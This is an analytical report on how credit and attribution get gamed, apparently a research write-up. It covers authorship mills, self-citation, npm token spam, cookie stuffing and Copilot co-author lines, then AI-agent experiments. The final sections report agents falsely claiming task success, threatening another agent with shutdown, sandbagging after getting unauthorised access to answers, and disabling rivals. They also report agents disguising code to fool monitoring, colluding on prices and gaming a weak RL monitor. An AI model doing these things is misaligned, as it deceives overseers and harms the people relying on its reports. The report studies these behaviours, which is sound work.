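Exposure alone may not punish researchers who take part in an authorship scheme. The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network presented itself as a research collective and put its name on papers as an affiliation or a funder, but investigators concluded in 2022 that it was selling authorship. More than 90% of the 278 authors whom McIntosh traced kept publishing, and the August 2026 study also linked 23% of them to a grant. Of the nearly 2,000 publications in the study's dataset, policy documents cited 57, clinical guidelines cited 12 and patents cited 480.

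An earlier study by McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026), in *Beyond Retractions*, examined a smaller set of 120 papers, which had 312 authors and had collected 7,042 citations. A graduate student at the University of Hong Kong was an author on all the network's papers. The university responded quickly when the investigators contacted it, and the student left the programme later that year. But publishers had retracted only three of the papers by late 2025, and the rest remained in the main databases without a notice.

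Digital Science (2025), the company where McIntosh works, reports that the network's name disappeared from new papers after the exposure. The disappearance is a poor measure of whether exposure worked, because sellers can easily drop a name. The customers kept their papers and their careers.

The 90% figure needs some care because the study did not compare these authors with similar scientists outside the network. Being on one of the papers also does not prove that someone paid, and honest authors ought to keep publishing. The failure to correct the papers is easier to judge, since their readers still get no warning.

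Formal findings of fraud seem to have consequences for colleagues as well as the guilty. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) studied the co-authors of researchers whose papers journals had retracted for fraud. Many of these co-authors published fewer papers in the following years. Neither a control group nor researchers whose papers were retracted for honest errors showed a similar decline. This is stronger evidence than the Pharmakon studies because it has comparison groups. It also shows that people can lose work over a colleague's fraud, which is why public opinion is a poor substitute for finding out who did what.

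### Paying less for the record

The other approach is to make a false record less valuable. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) found that Chinese universities offered between $30 and $165,000 for a single paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science. In 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and to rely less on paper counts.

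Some evidence suggests that bonuses mainly increase attempts to publish. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared countries and found that cash bonuses were associated with more submissions to the journal *Science*, without a matching increase in accepted papers. This doesn't show that ending bonuses reduced fraud. The Chinese change applied nationwide, which leaves no obvious comparison group, and a paper could still help its author get a job or promotion. The large number of authors in China excluded from Clarivate's 2025 list doesn't settle the question either, because the list covers eleven years of papers, many published before the change.

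Other reforms limit the use of metrics in hiring and funding. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, published in 2013, recommends that institutions not use journal impact factors to judge individual researchers. Since 2010, Germany's main research funder has limited how many publications applicants can list. If a committee considers only five papers, a sixth is worth little, so there is less reason to buy one. But each of the five becomes more valuable. A committee that ignores metrics also has to read the papers or rely on reputation, which brings its own biases. There are few good studies of how these reforms affect cheating.

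Quaderi mentions a more radical option, drawing lots between equally good proposals, which the Swiss National Science Foundation sometimes does. Quaderi doesn't recommend this, but one advantage is that an extra citation can't help applicants once they have reached the draw.

### Italy's promotion rules

The best evidence about incentives comes from a policy that increased them. A 2010 reform, partly a response to favouritism in appointments, required academics in Italy to hold a national qualification before a university could promote them to associate or full professor. In the sciences, the requirements included thresholds for articles, citations and a version of the h-index, and self-citations counted the same as other citations.

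*Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions* (Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2019) followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. Self-citation rose strongly after the promotion rules changed, particularly among assistant professors, associate professors and scientists with relatively few citations, who had the most to gain. Full professors could not be promoted further, so they serve as a rough comparison group.

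*The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) examined more than 15,000 Italian professors. It found that self-citation rates rose by an average of 9.5% after controlling for the number of earlier papers each professor could cite, the number of co-authors and other differences. The increase appeared in every discipline and rank, and there were few extreme cases. A typical researcher seems to have responded by adding a few references, which a screen for outliers would not catch.

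The claim that the whole country changed is more controversial. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, measured the share of each country's citations that came from within that country. Italy's share rose unusually fast after the reform, and they considered strategic self-citation and citation clubs the most likely explanation. D'Antuono and Ciavarella disputed this in a comment the same year. The measure has an obvious weakness, because it combines self-citations with ordinary citations between compatriots and depends on patterns of international collaboration.

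The studies of individuals avoid much of that problem, and they suggest that the rules probably caused some extra self-citation, concentrated among people with a reason to do it. This evidence doesn't show that most of the added references were irrelevant, or that the reform was worse overall than the favouritism it was meant to curb. Italy could have kept the thresholds and excluded self-citations, but that would have made the citation clubs more attractive.

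### arXiv's limit on submissions

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance.

Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had been doubling in two years, or growing about 2.9% a month, and would have reached roughly 41,500 had that trend continued. The actual figure was slightly higher, but this does not prove that the cap failed, because one month of data is too little to distinguish an effect from seasonal variation.

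The total is also a poor measure of this rule's effect. Most scientists never submit three papers in a month, so growth in the number of submitters could hide a sharp fall in submissions among the heaviest users. Or teams may be taking turns submitting, since the limit applies to the person who submits and a paper can have many authors. To distinguish these explanations, arXiv would need to compare the number of papers per author, rather than per submitter, before and after the cap. To judge the rule as a whole, it would also need to count the honest researchers who had a third paper ready and had to wait.

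### A ranking of the measures

No measure clearly passes all three parts of the test. The ranking below is based on both the strength of the evidence and the burden on honest researchers.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep easily inflated metrics out of pay and promotion rules | Italian scientists with more to gain increased self-citation more | Shows the harm of adding the incentive; the benefit of removing it is less certain |
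| 2 | Exclude self-citations and split credit among co-authors | The direct gain disappears by arithmetic | Authors can trade citations or leave out colleagues |
| 3 | Compare each entry with the work it describes | Finds definite errors with few false alarms | Does not identify the culprit, and no study measures deterrence |
| 4 | Suppress or delist journals, with a way back | Individual cases such as *Heliyon* | Honest authors share the penalty, and there is no good comparison group |
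| 5 | Screen for suspicious text, references or networks | Flagged papers are more likely to be retracted later | Most flags do not lead to a retraction, so each needs a human check |
| 6 | Limit the number of submissions | One month of totals after arXiv's cap | Too early to judge, and teams can take turns |
| 7 | Expose a scheme but leave its papers uncorrected | The Pharmakon name vanished, while most traced authors kept publishing | The false credit stays in the record |

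## What happened when software and online records began to pay?

Scientists add references and author names a few at a time, mostly by hand. In software and online commerce, programs write many of the records, and one person with a script can produce thousands of entries in a day. AI agents work under similar conditions.

### Git accepts any author name

Most programmers track their changes with a free tool called Git. Each Git commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the project. According to Git's official manual, these names can be almost any text and have "no effect on authentication". One option replaces the author's name, and another changes the date. A third, meant for reused or amended commits, credits the work to whoever is committing it, so an agent could take credit for a teammate's fix with a single command. Git can also record commits that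 change nothing, which makes commit counts easy to inflate.

Co-authors appear at the end of the commit message, on a line that is also free text and starts with "Co-authored-by", followed by a name and an email address.

For each commit, or saved change to code, the code-sharing website GitHub displays the account that matches the author's email address. Anyone who enters a stranger's address can therefore attach the stranger's profile and picture to a commit. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows a fake commit in the name of the chief executive of Vercel, a software company. The commit's web address made it look like part of a well-known project that had never accepted it. Cryptographic signatures help, but GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* warns that a committer's signature doesn't guarantee the author's consent.

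False names can mislead software as well as people. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* describes a test in which an AI reviewer approved malicious code because the commit carried a trusted developer's name.

### VS Code and the uninvited co-author

In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, credited the company's AI assistant, Copilot, with work it had not done. The editor has a setting that adds Copilot to commit messages as a co-author, and Microsoft changed its default three times in two weeks.

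| Version | Release date | Default | When the editor was meant to credit Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | March 2026 | off | Never, unless the user turned the setting on |
| 1.117 | 22 April 2026 | all | Whenever a commit contained AI-generated code, including short completions |
| 1.118 | 29 April 2026 | chatAndAgent | When code came from Copilot's chat or agent features |
| 1.119 | 6 May 2026 | off | Never, unless the user turned the setting on |

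A product manager at Microsoft proposed changing the default from "off" to "all", and the engineer Dmitriy Vasyura approved the change on 16 April, according to Rudra's *Typical Microsoft!* (2026). The new default does not appear in the release notes for version 1.117 (Visual Studio Code, 2026).

Version 1.117 also had a bug that credited Copilot with completions from other sources. The co-author line appeared even for users who had disabled all AI features. The editor added it after the user had finished the commit message, so users couldn't see it in advance. Rudra describes a developer who replaced Copilot's suggested message with their own and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

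Microsoft says this was a mistake. Vasyura apologised for turning the feature on without enough checking, and said the company had "no ill intent" and only wanted to support something that some customers expect and similar tools already do. The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that many users thought Microsoft was trying to pad Copilot's usage numbers.

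The public evidence doesn't settle Microsoft's motive. Microsoft chose the new default deliberately, and only the false credits were a bug. But it also announced in the notes for Visual Studio Code 1.118 that Copilot would be a co-author by default, which would be an odd thing to publicise in a covert scheme. GitHub was about to start charging for Copilot by usage, but nothing suggests that it measures usage from commit messages. Reports also conflict on whether Microsoft knew about the bug. Microsoft says testing missed it, but Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports a comment by Vasyura confirming that testing had caught the bug and the version shipped anyway.

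No known payment depended on the co-author line, and Copilot did nothing to obtain the credit, so this was not a credit-claiming exploit by an agent. False credit can still do harm, though. One user quoted by Windows Central feared that developers could lose their jobs if they appeared to have used an AI tool their employer had not approved. A software project at 3GPP, which develops standards for mobile networks, had to open an issue to remove a false Copilot line (3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*).

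Microsoft promised to ask for consent before adding the co-author line in future, and to add it only to AI-related changes. That doesn't correct old commits, so anyone who estimates Copilot's contribution by counting co-author lines will get inflated figures for late April and early May 2026, and perhaps later, since some people are slow to update.

The code editor added the co-author line automatically and without showing the user, so the line resembled a captured record. Automatic capture stops workers from editing the record, but the company that ran the editor also owned the assistant that got the credit. The same conflict of interest would arise if an agent's vendor supplied the only log of the agent's work.

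### tea.xyz paid for dependencies and got spam

Tea.xyz, a project to pay the developers of free software in a new cryptocurrency, is the clearest case of a payment rule attracting mass manipulation. Its co-founder, Max Howell, had created Homebrew, a widely used program for installing software, and earned nothing from it. *What happened to tea* (2026) puts the project's disclosed venture funding at roughly $17 million.

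Programmers share reusable pieces of software, called packages, through public registries. The largest registry that tea supported was npm, which hosts JavaScript packages. Each package lists its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. If thousands of packages depend on one package, its author has probably done something useful.

Developers registered a package with the tea project by adding a small file, tea.yaml, which linked the package to their account and digital wallet. The project then gave each package a score, teaRank, and distributed tokens every day in proportion to it. The exact formula is secret, but the score depended largely on how many other packages relied on the registered one, directly or indirectly. The project modelled teaRank on PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by the links that point to it.

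In *A Decentralized Protocol for Open-Source Developers to Capture the Value They Create*, the designers Howell, Borrel and colleagues rejected a rule based on installations because people could buy fake ones. They also acknowledged that most information about packages comes from users and is easy to fake. But fake dependencies are even cheaper than fake installations, because creating a package is free and adding a dependency takes one line.

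In February 2024, tea opened a trial in which participants earned points that were supposed to become tokens later. Some people tried to add their own tea.yaml files to other developers' projects, in effect claiming the owners' rewards. Others published thousands of empty packages that depended on one another. The daily number of new npm packages soon rose to more than seven times its normal level.

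Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025), in *Spilling the Tea*, measured the damage using a copy of the npm registry from 17 March 2025, which contained almost 3.9 million packages. They found 50,953 registered with tea and another 484,595 that depended on them. They classified a package as likely spam if it met three conditions:

1. its author first published it in 2024 or later;
2. it had no more than 350 downloads a week, a number that automated programs alone could produce;
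3. it was registered with tea or depended on other likely spam.

This filter, with a second pass over other packages by the same authors, flagged 207,101 packages, including 98.6% of those registered with tea. Only seven registered packages had more than 100,000 downloads a week.

An honest beginner with a new and unpopular package would fail this test, so the true share of spam may be somewhat lower than 98.6%, though it is unlikely to be much lower. Only 2.7% of the flagged packages had a unique arrangement of files, compared with 74% of the others in the study, and the filter didn't use that feature. Simple code was a poor indicator of spam, because many legitimate npm packages are tiny too.

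Estimates of the total number of tea spam packages vary a lot. *What happened to tea* cites research from August 2024 that classed about 70% of roughly 890,000 recent npm packages as tea spam. That would be more than 600,000 packages, three times the later count by Wyss and colleagues. The two studies presumably used different definitions of spam.

The spam came from 5,442 accounts, with an average of 38 flagged packages each. Wyss and colleagues looked for groups of accounts whose packages depended heavily on one another, and found that 88% of the spam belonged to such groups. One group of 157 accounts had published 38,064 packages, and another of only four accounts had published 7,224. The dependencies alone can't show whether a group was one person with many accounts or several people working together. Either way, the method was a larger version of the citation ring that Ibrahim and colleagues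 built around an invented scientist.

In November 2025, AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reported another batch. On 24 October, Amazon's researchers had introduced a detection rule that looked for tea.yaml files, copied or minimal code, predictable names and packages that depended on one another in a circle. By 12 November, they had reported more than 150,000 packages to a shared database of malicious software, although the packages contained no openly harmful code.

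AWS describes exponential growth from the 15,000 packages that another company had found in April 2024. Much of that increase probably reflects better detection, since Wyss and colleagues found that publication of new spam packages peaked in early 2024, and about 94% of the spam they identified was still online a year later. AWS also calls the attack "self-replicating", and some reports called it a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Burckhardt (2025), in *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm*, disputes the worm label and describes the same abuse that the security company Socket had tracked for nearly two years.

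### Attempts to repair the tea scheme

One of the two main defences in the project's formula, as Wyss and colleagues describe them, capped the share of a package's influence that it could pass to its dependencies and divided that share equally among them. If the cap is 50%, a package with a score of 100 and ten real dependencies passes 5 to each. If the owner adds ten fake dependencies, each of the 20 receives 2.5, so the fakes collect 25 in total. The cap doesn't limit how many packages a cheat can create.

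The other defence was to monitor for sudden changes in the number and arrangement of dependent packages. This might catch someone who publishes 5,000 packages overnight, but a cheat could add them gradually to imitate natural growth.

Wyss and colleagues recommend checking several measures together, such as downloads, GitHub activity and similarity between packages. A package with thousands of dependents and almost no downloads is suspicious, much like the paper Cabanac noticed with 107 citations and 62 downloads. They acknowledge that people have also faked npm downloads, but think it is harder to make many measures look natural at once.

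The registries also had to act, though they had never agreed to take part. RubyGems, the Ruby registry, tightened its publishing limits and blocked accounts. The clean-up temporarily delayed updates to its index, according to Socket's *tea.xyz Spam Plagues npm and RubyGems Package Registries*.

In November 2025, tea halted rewards for the affected period and promised new rules against spam. It launched the token on 4 June 2026. The price fell 75% in the first official hour, and a week later it was 86% below the public sale price of September 2025. People who had earned points in the trial complained that they weren't eligible for free tokens, so many spammers may have earned little or nothing. The expectation of payment had been enough to attract them, and their packages remained after the money was withheld.

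### How last-click attribution rewards the wrong advertisement

The tea scheme failed because the dependencies were fake. In online advertising, the credit can be wrong even when every entry in the record is accurate.

Suppose a shopper reads a review of a camera, sees an advertisement for it a week later, then types the shop's name into a search engine and clicks the sponsored link. The shop wants to know which of these produced the sale. Under last-click attribution, the final click gets all the credit. The rule is simple, and software can apply it to millions of sales. But it rewards whoever reaches shoppers just before they buy, when many have already decided to.

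Many shops also pay commissions to affiliates, websites that send them customers. When a visitor clicks an affiliate's link, the visitor's browser stores a small file called a cookie that identifies the affiliate. If the visitor buys something within a set period, often days or weeks, the shop finds the cookie and pays the affiliate.

In cookie stuffing, an affiliate plants that cookie without a real click. For example, a web page can load the shop's affiliate link inside an invisible image or frame, so the visitor never sees the shop's site or an advertisement for it. If the visitor later buys something from the shop anyway, the affiliate collects a commission.

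Cookie stuffing works best with shops that are already popular. Suppose an affiliate stuffs cookies into a million browsers, and 1% of those people would have spent $50 at the shop anyway. At a 5% commission, the affiliate earns $25,000 without adding any sales. If another affiliate had referred some of the buyers, the stuffed cookie can replace that affiliate's cookie, and the stuffer collects the commission instead.

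In 2008, eBay sued two of its largest affiliates over cookie stuffing, which forges the clicks that earn commissions. eBay had paid their businesses tens of millions of dollars in commissions, and the men behind them later pleaded guilty to wire fraud. A coupon website that shoppers visit moments before paying can take the last click without forging anything, so better fraud detection would not solve that problem.

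### eBay switched its advertising off

The direct way to find out whether advertisements produce sales is to stop showing them to some people and compare sales between the two groups. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis did this at eBay and published the results in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015).

The first test covered ads on searches that included eBay's own name. In March 2012, eBay stopped paying for these ads on the Yahoo and Microsoft search engines but kept them on Google for comparison. Of the lost clicks, 99.5% came back through the free search results. People who typed "eBay" were already trying to reach the site, and eBay had been paying for a link just above the free one. Last-click attribution had credited the paid link with their purchases.

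The larger experiment covered searches for products, such as "used guitar", where an advertisement might attract someone who wasn't thinking of eBay. eBay switched off these Google advertisements in about 30% of US media markets for roughly 60 days and left them on elsewhere. Sales in the affected areas fell by less than 1%, a drop too small to distinguish from no change.

Conventional analysis of eBay's data had suggested that the advertising had a return of more than 1,600%, even after adjusting for time and place. The experimental estimate was −63%, so eBay got back about 37 cents for each dollar it spent. The estimate has a wide margin of error, ranging from a loss of a few per cent to a loss of all the money spent or more.

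The conventional figure was so high because people who are about to buy also tend to search and click. The advertisements attracted some new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought anyway.

These results don't show that search advertising is generally useless, because nearly everyone in the United States had heard of eBay and the experiments measured short-term sales. A little-known shop would probably lose more customers than eBay did by stopping its search ads.

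A holdout estimates counterfactual credit by randomly withholding an advertisement from some people or places and observing what happens. It works for a whole campaign but not for a single sale. The eBay experiments measured how much the advertisements added in total, but could not show which of two buyers in the same city had bought because of one. A company that pays affiliates for each sale can set the total according to what the channel adds, but it still has to choose a rule for dividing the money.

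### When does a customer's silence count as success?

AI customer-service agents priced by outcome raise both of the difficulties found in online advertising. Even when their records are accurate, it can be unclear whether the agent produced the result the client is paying for.

Intercom charges 99 cents for each request that its AI agent, Fin, resolves, and it counts a request as resolved if the customer leaves without replying. This is a reasonable assumption, since people who get the answer they need often close the window without saying so, but some of those who leave will phone instead or complain elsewhere.

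Suppose 100 customers contact Fin. Thirty confirm that the answer helped, 50 leave silently and 20 ask for a person. The client pays for 80 resolutions, or $79.20. If everyone who left silently was satisfied, each real resolution cost 99 cents. If half of them had given up, there were only 55 real resolutions, at $1.44 each. If silence didn't count as a resolution, the client would pay only $29.70, and Intercom would earn nothing from satisfied customers who didn't reply.

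Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model assess the conversation. This should separate these customers better, because credit is inferred from the conversation rather than assumed. The model can assess whether the agent gave a plausible answer, but it can't check whether the customer's parcel arrived. A customer who solves the problem by telephoning the shop may leave no trace of that in the chat.

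There is no good evidence that either vendor has trained an agent to frustrate customers into leaving. The definition is best treated as an ambiguous credit rule that both sides agreed to, and clients can read it before they sign. The risk grows if a vendor automatically favours the version of its agent with the most billable resolutions, because a version that makes it slightly harder to reach a person could win without anyone intending it.

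Judging perfectly whether a customer got help would not solve the problem that eBay found, because some customers would have found the answer on the help page anyway. Similarly, some of the sales prospects for which Intercom charges $9.99 would have bought from the client anyway. An agent paid for each cancellation it prevents could raise its count especially easily by offering discounts to people who were only asking about their bill and recording them as saved customers.

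## Do AI agents claim credit they have not earned, and does the reward rule matter?

In experiments, AI agents sometimes overrate their own answers, report work that nobody did, or disguise their code as another agent's, but usually nothing depended on who got the credit. A model that overrates its answer may be a poor judge, and one that falsely reports a task as finished may have had no better option. To find out whether a credit rule causes false claims, researchers have to train similar agents under different rules and compare them, which few have done.

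### How models rate their own work

In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models each wrote 35 questions, and all 12 answered the full set of 420. Every model then scored every answer, including its own, from 1 to 10, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. The ranking excludes the scores models gave their own answers, which leaves 55,440 peer judgements (12 answers to each of 420 questions, each scored by 11 other models).

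Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers scored them, though several showed no real difference or rated themselves lower. Some of the gap may come from generosity rather than favouritism. If a model gives every answer a 9 and the other judges average 7.5, it will appear to overrate itself by 1.5 points even though it doesn't favour its own answers. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these explanations. Hiding the models' names may not help much, since a model might still recognise or prefer its own style.

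Self-scores also tracked accuracy less closely than peer scores did. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy was 0.904, compared with 0.538 for its self-score. Peer scores therefore accounted for about 82% of the variation in accuracy, and self-scores for about 29%. With only 12 models, the self-score correlation is very uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a range from zero to 0.85. Still, a system that can choose between the two should use peer scores.

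Peer scores were less reliable on questions the models had written themselves. One of the researchers graded a sample of the answers by hand, and on 540 of them the correlation with peer scores was only 0.52. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another, with an average correlation of 0.609 between pairs.

This experiment did not reward models for ranking higher, so it is good evidence of biased judgement but no evidence of strategic lying. If a high rank did bring rewards, a model could improve its rank by marking down its rivals, even if self-scores were left out.

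### Dividing credit and blame in pairs

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied how 400 pairs of agents assigned credit and blame for joint work in a game that 764 people had already played. In each of 60 rounds, each member of a pair chose one of nine places to look for food. Places with more food carried a higher risk of a predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the gain or loss equally. Each member then estimated its share of the credit for a success or the blame for an attack, from 0 to 1.

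On average, the agents claimed 0.031 more of the credit than of the blame, while people claimed 0.081 more. By this measure, the agents were less than half as self-serving.

The measure misses some overclaiming. An agent that claims 70% of the credit for every success and 70% of the blame for every failure scores zero, even though its partner did half the work. The married couples mentioned earlier tended to overclaim in this way, for bad activities as well as good ones. So the result doesn't contradict *Agents-as-Peers*, which measured something else. The result also comes from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with written instructions that made some agents cautious and others bold. The agents' answers about credit had no effect on what they earned.

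The study also found that both people and agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. In people this link was stronger after an attack than after a success, whereas in agents it was weaker. An agent's account of a failure may therefore be less informative than a person's about who took the risk. Okada and colleagues caution against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

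### Managers that report work nobody did

A false report of success is closer to a credit-claiming exploit, because the agent has seen that the work isn't done. Compassion in Machine Learning tested for this in 2026 with an office simulation, Manager Coercion Bench. The model being tested needs another AI worker, Atlas, to do a simple task, but Atlas politely declines every time. The model can message Atlas again, report the task as complete or report it as failed. Some versions omit the option to report failure.

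Six models each had 30 conversations per version, covering ten office tasks three times each. Only Grok-4.3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro falsely reported success. Each did so in at least 20 of 30 conversations when it had no way to report failure. When the models could report failure, false reports of success fell to 0 for Grok and 1 for Gemini.

Two models lied much more often when they had no option to admit failure, but the missing option did not force them to lie. A model could also keep writing to Atlas until the conversation ended, and GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two Claude models never falsely claimed success. Grok lied 0 out of 30 times when it could admit failure, but a true rate of nearly 10% could produce that result by chance.

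The experiment also varied the stakes by telling the model, in one version, that it would lose the account if the task wasn't done. Without that threat, and still with no way to report failure, Gemini's false reports fell from about two thirds of conversations to 5 out of 30, while Grok's stayed roughly the same. This is some of the best evidence that an agent will misreport its work more often when the report affects whether it keeps the job. But it comes from only one model and a few dozen conversations, and the threat existed only in the text. The experiment also tested a single threat rather than a credit rule, and the model had no chance to learn from the consequences.

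The four models from developers other than Anthropic threatened Atlas with being shut down in 89 of 120 conversations in the default version, while the Claude models did so in 1 of 60. This difference may be partly because Atlas was nearly always a Claude model itself. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek threatened Atlas but reported honestly, so models that bully other agents don't necessarily lie about results. Compassion in Machine Learning has since tested newer models, so these results shouldn't be used as a current ranking of developers.

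Developers' safety documents contain related cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites one from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution so that its score would not arouse suspicion. The false claim was about where the answer came from. An auditor who looked only for implausibly good results would probably have missed the deception.

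### Who believes a false report?

A false report earns nothing if other agents recognize it as false. Anthropic tested whether a model could detect such reports by having it make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied about facts that mattered. Its reports overlapped with the others', so the model could identify the liar from the contradictions, but nobody warned it to look for them.

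When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. More capable judges may therefore make false claims less rewarding, at least where other reports contradict those claims. Often no other report will, for example when only one agent worked on a file and no teammate has an independent account of what it did there.

### Disguised code and a truce

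In the Anthropic experiment where agents disguised their code, researchers put three copies of the same model in conflict. Each copy had to translate the same Python program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies worked for up to four hours, and the researchers repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

Each agent soon found its work overwritten and assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' processes. In one run, Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program report its language as "typescript" so that a rival's monitoring program would identify it as the rival's own work and leave it alone. Opus 4.8 gave a hostile script a harmless-sounding name so that other agents wouldn't find it.

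An agent that disguises its program in this way gives another agent the recorded credit for its own work. An agent could use the same skill to shift blame, since sabotage under another agent's name makes that agent look responsible. For attribution purposes, a program's description of itself is therefore a declared record, even when another program reads it automatically.

Newer models usually settled the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement. Agents in the more peaceful runs often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to intervene. But a truce doesn't mean the agents behaved well throughout, since in some Mythos runs one agent locked the others out before relenting.

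Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest program would win. In one, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning not to be seen "metric shopping". The other agents accepted the contest and conceded when they lost. Influencing which results count is subtler than editing a log, because the agent can gain even if every test result is accurate. Teams that let their agents propose how to measure contributions should expect some of this.

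### Innocent behaviour that looks like credit-claiming

Agents can also produce suspicious records without trying to gain anything. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, with nobody dividing credit among them, the typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent wrote most of the code in the files it worked on and hardly touched anyone else's. The agents were more likely avoiding conflicting edits than guarding their contributions, though an auditor might suspect the latter. Conflicting edits had caused older models to abandon much of their work.

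Similar work is also weak evidence of theft, because agents can produce the same thing independently. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the project the same name. Several agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on what to write about, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

In a pricing game, Anthropic told each agent to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Trading praise would need much the same kind of cooperation, so it is reasonable to worry that agents would start doing it without being told to. Anthropic didn't test that. There is also an important difference between prices and credit, because sellers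 can all profit at the customer's expense, but agents sharing a fixed pot can't all gain.

### Park's test of three credit rules

Unlike the experiments so far, Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 student project at Stanford University, changed the rule that divides a team's reward. Park trained teams of three agents to solve short programming problems, to test whether the rule affected how badly the team fooled its judge.

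Each agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B with its own small set of trainable weights. The agents took turns in a group chat for up to eight turns, until one submitted a final program. Their instructions described the chat as private, but a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the whole chat and the program and gave the team a reward between 0 and 1. This monitor never saw the tests for the program. Park ran them separately and recorded the results without using them in training.

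Let r_w be the monitor's reward and r_g the true pass rate. The main measure is the over-reward gap:

r_w − r_g

A team that gets a reward of 0.8 for a program that fails its test has a gap of 0.8. Park compared three rules for the credit r_i that goes to agent i:

- **Shared reward:** r_i = r_w, so everyone gets the team's full reward.
- **Counterfactual credit:** r_i = r_w − r_w′, where r_w′ is the monitor's reward after the system resamples agent i's contribution and leaves the others as they were.
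- **Individual grades:** r_i is the score that the monitor gives directly to agent i.

This version of counterfactual credit compares an agent's contribution with another sampled from the same agent, whereas the earlier definition compared it with no contribution at all. An agent whose attempts are all equally good would therefore get roughly zero credit. That is acceptable in training, where the aim is to reinforce better attempts, but it would be a poor basis for payment.

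For each problem, a team made four attempts. Training then calculated how much better or worse each attempt was than the average of the four:

advantage = (r_w − average r_w) / (standard deviation of r_w + a tiny constant)

Park multiplied this number by each agent's own credit to decide how strongly to reinforce what the agent had written. The teams trained for 240 steps on a pool of 200 problems, and Park repeated the training five times for each rule, with a different random seed each time. The final test used 50 new problems from the HumanEval+ collection.

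| Team and rule | True pass rate | Monitor's reward | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three agents, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Three agents, individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

The figures after ± are standard errors across the five runs. On average, the team with counterfactual credit solved 30 of the 50 problems, compared with 25 under shared reward and 24 under individual grades. Yet the monitor gave it the lowest reward of the three teams.

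Counterfactual credit's advantage on the gap looks real. It beat both individual grades and shared reward by 0.22, which is about four standard errors of the difference for individual grades and about two and a half for shared reward. Its advantage over shared reward in true pass rate is much less certain, at about one and a half standard errors.

Individual grades and shared reward produced the same gap, 0.25, so the table doesn't support Park's conclusion that individual grades produced the most gaming. The claim that the effect of the rule grew with training is also doubtful. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 under counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 under individual grades, so the difference between them barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.22.

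### Why the monitor overpaid, and why counterfactual credit may have helped

The monitor tended to reward the appearance of careful work. In one case, it gave a score of 0.8 to code that failed every test and praised the team for its understanding, discussion and "peer review". Another program was supposed to count how often one piece of text appears in another, including overlaps, so that "aa" appears twice in "aaa". It missed the overlaps and also received 0.8.

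Across all 1,000 test results, programs that failed received an average reward of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 for programs that passed. The monitor gave a failing program at least 0.5 in 40.5% of all cases, and gave a passing one less than 0.5 in 1.3%. About half of the programs failed, so roughly four out of five failures got a reward of 0.5 or more. A team could therefore raise its reward by sounding competent, with little risk.

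Counterfactual credit relies on the same easily misled monitor, so it isn't obvious why it should help. It may help because talk about process is easier to replace than good code. If all three agents praise the team's careful review, resampling one agent's remarks hardly changes the monitor's score, so that agent gets almost no credit for them. Park did not test this explanation.

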